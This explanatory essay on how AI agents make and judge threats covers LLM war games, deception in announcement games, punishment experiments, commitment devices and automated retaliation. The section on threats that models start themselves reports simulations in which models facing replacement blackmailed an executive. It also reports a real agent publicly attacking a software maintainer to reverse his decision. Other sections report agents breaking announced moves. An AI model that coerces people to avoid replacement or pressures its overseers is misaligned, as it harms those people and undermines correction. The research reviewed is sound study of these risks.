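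This result may reflect the scenarios' stories rather than their deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of the story. The stories with deadlines were also more alarming. One prompt described defeat as the end of the nation's independence and included the words "all options must be considered". Another presented a first strike as the only way to survive.

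The same concern applies to one of Payne's most quoted findings, that no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding. The prompts for several scenarios warned that backing down would lead to one loss after another, and the scoring did not reward a settlement. A model that refused to concede under those conditions might concede readily in a dispute over a delivery date.

Payne also argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, citing the three games in which models played against themselves. The two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, and their game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly, played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The two copies of Gemini rated each other the least credible and made their first nuclear move on turn 1. Each pair played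 only one game, and Claude and GPT-5.2 played different scenarios, so the effect of credibility can't be determined from this comparison. The results are consistent with Schelling's point that a threat deters only when combined with an assurance.

All three companies have since replaced the models in the study with newer ones. Payne recommends repeating the games on later models and says some follow-up work is under way.

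### Whether an announcement binds

Payne's models could gain by surprising each other. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's honesty depends on what it stands to gain. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six different games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move. Announcements carried no penalty and were not binding. The researchers could compare the plan with the announcement to see whether an agent that broke its word had planned to do so when it made the announcement.

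One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each person scores higher individually by ordering the expensive meal. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements, typically announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2 points each. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, broke 98.4 per cent. They announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points each.

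These two rates are almost identical, but GPT-5.2 was breaking promises, while Llama's behaviour was more like dropping a threat. To tell whether an agent follows through on punishments, we therefore need to know what kind of commitment it breaks as well as how often.

| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
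| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishery) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so agents gain by announcing their effort honestly. In the volunteer's dilemma, one agent has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses, so each agent wants the others to think it won't be the one to step in. The paper's introduction gives 0 to 98.6 per cent as the range for a single model, but the lower figure is Claude's and the upper one is Llama's. Each model's range is still more than 60 percentage points wide. A developer who found that an agent kept its word in one kind of deal could conclude very little about whether it would do so in another.

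When the agents broke their word, they had usually planned to. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaches appeared in the private plan. A seller that could read the buyer's private reasoning could therefore often spot a bluff. But when GPT-5.2 broke its word in the volunteer's dilemma, the plan had included the breach only 4.5 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the move.

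Experience made the agents more honest in some cases and less honest in others. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, after it had seen the results. In the volunteer's dilemma, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10 per cent to more than 30.

The researchers then mixed models from different companies. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it announced last, because it had heard more announcements to believe. The gap appeared in the first round and hadn't closed by the tenth. The gaps were small in most of the other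 games, because believing an announcement there doesn't benefit the announcer as directly.

If models treat threats the same way, a seller's agent that treats announcements as binding will give in to any bluff, and one that treats them as non-binding will ignore even a sincere threat. The credibility of the buyer's threat would then depend on which company's model the seller uses, as well as on the buyer's record. This extrapolation needs some care because the games contained no threats or punishments, and every agent was prompted to maximise its own outcome. An agent instructed to keep its word might behave differently.

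Making an announcement may also make an agent's behaviour steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied four small models in repeated two-player games. Without communication, the models changed their move between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time. When each could send a one-sentence message before moving, the rate fell to 18.9 per cent. Two of the models accounted for most of the drop, because without messages they switched moves almost every round, whatever their partner did. A buyer's agent that alternated like this between punishing and forgiving would give the seller no reason to be punctual. However, the study measured only how steady the models were, so it doesn't show whether they did what their messages promised.

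### Paying to punish

Public goods games come closer to the buyer's problem, because punishing costs the punisher money and brings no direct gain. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba, play the game from the 16-city study of antisocial punishment. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three. In the human data Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

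| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment didn't raise contributions at any model size. One reason may be that the agents often punished the wrong players. Three of the six models punished higher contributors more, and only the largest model clearly focused its punishment on low contributors. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because the amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next.

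The small declines in the table matter less than the absence of a large gain. The figures with punishment match those from prompts that called it a "deduction". When the prompts called it a "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than it had without punishment. The software also counted any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

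Teo's agents also changed their behavior little at the end of the game, so backward induction, which undermines threats in theory, would have had little effect on them. The largest model contributed about as much as before even when the prompt stated that this was the final round. Backward induction may matter more with stronger models. Teo cites another researcher's benchmark of 25 models, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game of known length. A seller's agent built on one of those models might well infer that nobody has a reason to punish the last late delivery.

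Models larger than Teo's have shown a different preference. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and one without sanctions. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

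When people played this game in an earlier experiment, nearly all of them joined the group with sanctions, and they gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Agents running on Llama 3.3 also joined that group almost every time, and they contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the people did. But they gave only about one punishment for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o gave virtually no punishments. All nine versions the researchers tested rewarded more often than they punished.

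Rewards don't reduce the group's total in this game, since a token given as a reward passes to another player, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether models that rely on rewards understand deterrence at all. The experiment may not answer that, because GPT-4o, Llama and the other conventional models contributed so reliably that they had hardly anybody to punish. *Internal vs. External* offers some independent evidence that agents are reluctant to punish, since the agents in its discussions wanted an overseer to impose any penalties.

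The study also included early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They gave more punishments per reward, up to 0.88, but most of them cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average, often explaining that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. A buyer's agent that reasons like this would probably not punish late deliveries. However, newer models have replaced all the models in the study, and two of the reasoning versions, including the one that punished most, played only one game.

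Players in Teo's game and in this one couldn't announce a punishment beforehand, and in Payne's simulation carrying out a threat could benefit the agent that made it. So none of these experiments tested whether an agent would carry out a threat after the target had defied it, when doing so would leave the agent worse off. A company could run that test on its own agent quite easily, by putting it through the same failed threat a thousand times, counting how often it suspended the order, and comparing the result with the 40 per cent that deters the seller. Because the models' behaviour varied so much between games, the company would need to repeat the test with different wordings, costs and deadlines before relying on the result.

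### Threats that models start themselves

In the experiments so far, a threat was a normal move in the game. Other researchers have tested whether a model will threaten somebody without being asked to. In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

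Fortune (2025) pointed out that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. The rates therefore measure what the models did when their options were this limited, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed less often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test.

The rates measure how often the models made threats, and the tests don't show whether the models would have carried them out. This kind of blackmail has the same weakness as the buyer's threat, because once the replacement had gone ahead, the model would gain nothing by exposing the affair and might no longer be running. A target who realized this could ignore the threat, unless the model had already arranged for the emails to go out automatically. Few people would take that risk, so even a doubtful threat is dangerous.

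Smaller models blackmailed less in *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which tests the same scenario on seven open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion, blackmailed in 28 per cent of runs, while Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, did so in only 3 per cent. Three models never did. Size therefore seems to matter less than training. Instructions matter too. Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, blackmailed more often when its prompt encouraged it to use all available information, including personal information, to achieve its goals.

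All the models in the 2025 tests now have successors, and the newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI seem to blackmail far less in this scenario. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that one model's rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell to zero after researchers trained it on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about their ethical dilemmas. This surprised the researchers because the training contained only conversation, while in the tests the model acted on its own using software tools. Training on cases that closely resembled the tests improved the test scores but not behaviour in separate audits.

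A low score on a well-known test can still mislead if the model recognises the test. Anthropic (2026) looked for other failures that summer in simulations with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and still found some. The same post describes a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

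That agent seems to have done the harm without threatening it first, which is how Schelling thought compellence often has to work. It could do so because it had almost nothing to lose by publishing an article. Punishers are usually doubted because following through would hurt them too, so that doubt offers little protection against agents that lose nothing by punishing. A company could reasonably worry more that its agent will post damaging claims about a supplier than that it will suspend an order at a loss.

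### Acting on what a threat is worth

The target of a threat has to judge how credible it is and then act on that judgement. Models may be better at judging than at acting. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects, where each deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents rated how much they trusted the others, and they carried these ratings into the next.

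The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this knowledge did not significantly improve their results until the researchers also gave them guidance on how to use the ratings. The guidance raised the share of negotiations ending in agreement by up to 23 percentage points. By analogy, a seller's agent might correctly estimate that the buyer punishes half of all late deliveries, well above the 40 per cent at which late delivery stops being profitable, and still deliver late. Payne saw something similar when Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that no strike would come.

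Agents can also give way too easily. Before the researchers introduced the ratings, GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning switched off reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of negotiations, but in about two-thirds of them at least one agent accepted less than it would have got by walking away. With reasoning on, that happened in about 15 per cent. An agent that accepts deals worse than no deal is an easy target for threats, because the threatener may never have to show whether it would follow through.

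Payne's models, by contrast, made no concessions. Their instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Payne's prompts described backing down as a disaster, while most of Sarker and colleagues' agents were told to treat any acceptable agreement as a success. Researchers have started to deliberately shape how agents respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can treat a threat to a stand-in goal as seriously as a threat to a real goal. A company that gives its agent only a general instruction to "reach a deal" or "protect our interests" may be deciding, without meaning to, how the agent will respond to threats.

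## How can a machine make a threat believable?

Even if an agent is certain to suspend the next order, its threat will not deter a seller who thinks it is bluffing. The seller in the supplier example delivers on time only if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 40 per cent, so the buyer has to give it evidence that the chance is that high. The buyer could set up an automatic trigger, lock money away, point to its agent's record, train the agent to punish, or let the seller read the agent's code. These methods differ in what the seller can check and how the buyer could cheat.

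### Triggers and deposits

The simplest device is an automatic trigger. The buyer's ordering system might lock out any late supplier for a month, whatever the agent or its managers want by then. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, argues that such a device can be convincing because it is separate from the agent and simple enough for an outsider to understand. The seller needs to understand one rule rather than the language model behind the buyer's agent, but it also needs to know that the rule is switched on, what sets it off, and that nobody can override it. The last point is the hardest to check, because a demonstration of the lock wouldn't show whether a manager has a password that opens it. Leskelä also points out that an agent may have arranged its surroundings in advance to let it escape the commitment. The buyer might, for example, have a second account that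 the lock doesn't cover.

A smart contract makes an override harder to hide. It is a program that can hold money and runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. Nobody, including its creator, can change it once it is deployed. The buyer could deposit 13 in a contract that destroys the money if a delivery is late and the buyer doesn't suspend the next order, and otherwise returns it. A deposit of 13 is just large enough to rule out a private settlement. The seller can check the rule and the balance itself. It should also check where a forfeited deposit goes, because the buyer would lose nothing if the money went to an account the buyer secretly owned.

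However, the contract can't tell when a truck arrived, so somebody has to report the delivery. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that users may feed such systems false information and that intermediaries may take bribes to misreport. If the buyer can get a late delivery recorded as on time, it keeps its deposit without punishing anyone. An attacker might also flood the network so that an opponent's commitment never arrives. So although a smart contract reduces the seller's need to trust the buyer, it makes the seller depend more on whoever supplies the contract's information.

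### Records and training

A record of past punishments supports a threat only if it is complete, the same agent earned it, and the stakes were similar. The buyer could fake a record by inventing suppliers and punishing them in public, and Sun and colleagues note that false identities are a bigger problem with bots than with people. Leskelä adds that if the stakes rise over time, most agents will behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever they would do later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes one version of this, "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Similarly, a buyer might carry out a threatened suspension that costs it 2 to protect its reputation, but not one that costs 200. And if the buyer retrains its agent or switches to another company's model, the seller is dealing with a new agent under the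 old name.

The buyer can also train its agent to have punishment as a goal. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent whose aims differ from one's own. In an example Leskelä takes from this literature, a manager whose job is to keep the company in the market rather than make a profit will fight newcomers that the owners would tolerate. To believe the threat, the seller would have to verify how the buyer trained the agent and that it is dealing with that same agent. Leskelä suggests training an agent for a single negotiation while the other side watches, but doubts that such a narrow agent could enforce the outcome. Training an agent to be vengeful may also be unwise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls vengefulness a crude way to sustain cooperation and favors punishments calibrated to avoid needless harm.

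The buyer could rule out a swapped model by using cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model itself. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that this worked for models as large as GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model normally. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the model would punish a late delivery next month. A less demanding alternative is to monitor agents and penalise any that cheat, but this fails if an agent gains more from a single breach than it loses from the penalty.

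### Programs that read each other

Code can be stronger evidence than a record because it specifies what an agent will do in situations that haven't arisen yet. For example, the two firms in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma could play it only once, each submitting a program that reads the other firm's program before choosing. Each firm gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and cheats otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and earn 2 each. If one firm submitted a different program, the other firm's CliqueBot would cheat and the first firm would get 0 at best, so neither gains by changing its program. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program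 back to 1984.

CliqueBot's threat to cheat is fully credible because the other firm can read the program, and the program can't reconsider its choice later. But CliqueBot also cheats against a program that differs from it by a single space. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains a better program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate rather than get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the system can verify from the programs' code that a proof of "both FairBots cooperate" would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that statement, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.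 As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can cheat a FairBot that cooperates with it.

A third kind of program runs the other program instead of proving anything about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the result. If that probability is 5 per cent, and the program copies its simulated opponent's move, two such programs always cooperate. Each starts a chain of 19 simulations on average. If a program always cheats, the other program cooperates with it only one time in twenty, so it earns only 0.15 on average. This method also works with programs that are difficult to read.

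These results assume that each side sees the other's actual program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that in practice an agent may only be able to question its opponent, or may know little more than the opponent's model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found counterintuitive results even in single games between programs that fully see each other's code.

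Language models can read simple programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to hide anything. When models in the same study wrote programs to play against each other, those told to deceive sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead its reader, although this didn't earn them substantially more than their opponents.

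Nobody can read a large language model's weights the way they can read CliqueBot's code. A buyer whose agent runs on such a model would therefore do better to put the punishment in a short program that the model can't change, and show the seller that program.

### A target that would rather not look

Inspection can benefit both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company may have told it to steal everything. If she can't check, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. She is then $16,250 better off on average,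 and the company is $25,000 better off.

Threats are different, and Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games only the simulated player gains. The supplier example is one such game if the buyer can build an agent that is bound to punish late delivery. If the seller can't inspect the agent, and assumes that the buyer will do whatever is cheapest after a late delivery, it delivers late and gains 4. If it can inspect the agent, the buyer will build one that punishes, and the seller will deliver on time and gain nothing, so being able to verify the threat leaves the seller 4 worse off.

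A seller therefore has good reason to help verify a promised bonus but not a threatened punishment. Leskelä concludes that AI systems may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because most ways of proving a commitment require some effort from the other side. Simple triggers are an exception, since the target can hardly avoid understanding them.

### Extortion and the advantage of going first

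The programs that sustain cooperation can also sustain very unequal bargains. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that program equilibria include every outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the first firm submits a program that cheats 60 per cent of the time against one particular program and always cheats against any other. The second firm submits that particular program, which cooperates with the first firm's program and cheats against everything else. The first firm then earns 2.6 on average and the second earns 0.2. If the second firm submitted anything else, the first firm's program would always cheat and the second firm would get nothing. The first firm would also get nothing if it asked for less, because the second firm's program would cheat against the changed program.

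The same applies to the discount that the buyer demanded from the seller. If the seller thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the buyer will suspend an order worth 10, it will pay up to 4 to avoid this. If the buyer can prove that it will suspend the order, the seller will pay almost 10. Proof therefore more than doubles what the buyer can extract with the same punishment.

Smart contracts can also respond to one another, so whoever commits first can threaten to punish the other side for trying to commit. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate this with the letters that British prime ministers write to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation should deter an attack, but it would provoke one if an enemy could read it and had already ordered its own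 submarines to strike in response to a letter calling for retaliation.

Landis and Schwartzbach found a similar weakness in a published design for an escrow contract, which holds a payment until the goods arrive. Suppose a buyer pays 70 for an item it values at 100, and also puts down a deposit of 20 that it loses if it falsely disputes the delivery. The buyer should gain 30. But the seller can first deploy a contract that will send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If the buyer refuses, it gets its money back and gains nothing. It does better to comply, because it then gets the item, loses only the deposit and gains 10. The seller receives 70 with or without the attack, so it would do this only out of spite. The attack works only if the buyer can also deploy a contract, because otherwise it can't make the commitment the seller demands. A rival design, which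 sends disputes to an outside judge and can make either side lose its deposit, resists the attack.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes another profitable attack. The first of several competing sellers on a cryptocurrency exchange could charge a monopoly price by committing to undercut any rival that refused to charge even more. Landis and Schwartzbach believed that blockchains were still too limited to run this attack in 2024, and published it as a warning. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent learned, without anyone planning it, to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of cooperating. They expect agents to compete to commit first, possibly by blocking other agents' messages.

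### Automated nuclear threats

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, which may still be active in some form. Leskelä describes Soviet control systems that sensor input alone could trigger, but *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that kept a person in the chain. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Retaliation still depended on what that officer did. Leskelä notes that the Soviet government hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, which limited its value as a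 deterrent, since a system can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make a nuclear threat more convincing by asking British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement.

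| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for defying it | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived risk of accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent favoured defying the threat, depending on the version. Automation didn't significantly change how threatening participants found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that their wording had exaggerated the contrast, because it stated outright that either Putin or a computer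 would make the final decision. They removed those sentences for the second study, and the effect on support for defying Russia was no longer statistically significant.

Because so few members of Parliament took part, the researchers showed each one both versions, in random order. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in either case, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. If only credibility mattered, their willingness shouldn't have changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Because they saw both versions, the MPs may also have noticed that the comparison was about automation and answered accordingly.

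The experiments left out the problem of verification by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove it had such a system. It probably wouldn't show anyone the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, governments have a reason to say they have automated when they haven't. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. Still, Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim might make a target consider backing down.

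### Pledges to keep humans in control

Some nuclear powers have publicly ruled out automation of this kind. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, while Russia has not. AI Frontiers reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. It also reports that section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. Under Chinese command rules, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

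In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They called for a legally binding agreement among more of the nine nuclear-armed states, which each signatory would also write into its own law. A government would face worse consequences for breaking a formal pledge, but they concede that checking compliance might be impossible. Inspectors would have to prove that a government had no automatic launch system, which is as hard as it is for the seller to prove that nobody can open the buyer's lock.

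## What goes wrong when punishment is automatic?

A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons makes its threats somewhat less credible, but those people may catch mistakes. If a buyer instead puts an automatic lock on its ordering system, the seller knows that nobody will relent after a late delivery, but nobody can step in if the lock engages when it shouldn't.

### Suspending sellers who were on time

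Suppose the buyer's system catches every late delivery but also records some punctual ones as late, perhaps because the scanner at the gate was down when the truck arrived. Constant lateness costs the two companies a combined 1 a month, and each wrongful suspension costs them 12. Even if the threat keeps the seller punctual, it costs the companies more than it saves them when more than one in twelve punctual deliveries triggers a suspension.

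| Average result per month | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspensions, every delivery late | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Automatic suspension, no false alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarm after 1 punctual delivery in 20 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| After 1 in 12 | −0.83 | −0.17 | −1 |
| After 1 in 5 | −2 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| After 1 in 2 | −5 | −1 | −6 |

Constant lateness would cost the buyer 5 a month, while a false alarm costs it only 2, so the buyer gains from the system as long as the seller still has a reason to be punctual. A seller who is always late gains 4 and loses 10 every month, so punctuality remains the better choice until six in ten punctual deliveries set off the lock. When the error rate is between one in twelve and six in ten, the lock deters lateness and the buyer would like to keep it, although the two companies together would be better off without it.

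The buyer and seller could avoid this by bargaining. With one false alarm in ten, the seller could pay the buyer 4.9 a month to accept late deliveries, and each would be 0.1 better off. But they would have to agree on this before the buyer makes the automatic punishment irreversible.

Once the threat works and the seller always delivers on time, every alarm is false, and the buyer knows it. An agent that judged each alarm afresh would excuse them all, and the seller could then deliver late without being punished. The buyer therefore has to punish a seller it believes is innocent or lose the deterrent. Someone who could look up where the truck had been would avoid this choice, at least when the records were good.

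Genuine accidents add to the problem. Suppose one truck in twenty breaks down and the scanner misreads one punctual delivery in twenty. Each rate is below one in twelve, but with both, the seller is suspended in almost one month out of ten, which costs the pair about 1.2 a month.

Errors may also happen all at once. Across a thousand contracts, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred produces about ten wrongful suspensions a month. Together these cost 120, far less than the 1,000 a month that lateness would. But the same software handles every contract. If a fault in its clock marks every delivery late for one month, the suspensions cost 12,000, as much as a year of lateness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists correlated failures among similar agents as a separate risk, and warns that errors that would be acceptable in isolation can compound in a network.

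### Programs that hit back

A seller's agent may respond to a wrongful suspension by holding up the next shipment. The buyer's system will then register a late delivery, correctly this time, and suspend again.

The standard model of automatic punishment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two programs that play tit for tat, each copying the other's last move. With the payoffs Press and Dyson used, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round the other copies the defection, while the program that made the mistake copies the other's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round. Tit for tat responds to retaliation as it would to a fresh offence, so the pattern continues until one of them makes another mistake.

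That second mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. If the program due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the program due to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until another mistake has them taking turns again. In the long run, they divide their time as follows.

| Pattern | Average payoff to each | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 1/4 |
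| They take turns defecting | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1/4 |

They average 2.25, exactly what they would get by tossing a coin before every move. P. Molander published this result in 1985, and Glynatsi confirmed it in *Another side of Tit For Tat* (2017) by simulating 500-round matches at many error rates.

Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise the long-run average payoff. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that programs of this sort settle into the same long-run mix of patterns however they start, and the error rate determines only how long that takes. If each program gets one move in a hundred wrong, its expected payoff is 2.88 in round 12, 2.38 in round 100 and almost exactly 2.25 in round 300. Companies that deal with each other once a month would take 25 years to play 300 rounds, and someone would surely have raised the problem by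 then, but two agents that trade once a second would take only five minutes.

Buyers and sellers usually act in turn rather than at the same moment, which makes automatic punishment more damaging. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) examines games in which players alternate moves. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection leads to unbroken mutual punishment, because each move repeats the one before. Only a second mistake restores cooperation. If mistakes are rare, the pair spends half its time cooperating and half punishing, so the average payoff falls to about 2.

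Under tit for tat, each side at least returns no more harm than it received. If each side instead hit back ten per cent harder than it had been hit, the harm would double about every seven retaliations.

People respond badly to strict reciprocity too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidental errors reduced cooperation when a person's partner played tit for tat. Tit for tat owes some of its reputation to winning two tournaments between programs in the 1980s, neither of which included errors. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments with a pool of 195 strategies and found none that did well everywhere. Quick retaliation helped in short matches, but the strategies that succeeded in matches with errors were more generous.

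The best-known case of fast programs reacting to one another is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the price of a heavily traded American stock-index future fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. In a joint report, American market regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling 75,000 contracts at a pace set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds. The crash shows that feedback between simple rules can move prices sharply before anyone has time to persuade the parties to stop, but it isn't evidence about retaliation itself, because none of these programs was punishing another.

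Some analysts fear "flash wars" between automated armed forces on similar grounds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is sceptical. Its *Algorithmic Stability* reports two crisis games from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. Some players knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had built AI into its military and some did not. In the opening crisis, this knowledge made no significant difference to the responses they chose, and more than 60 per cent of each group combined different kinds of measures, such as diplomatic and economic ones.

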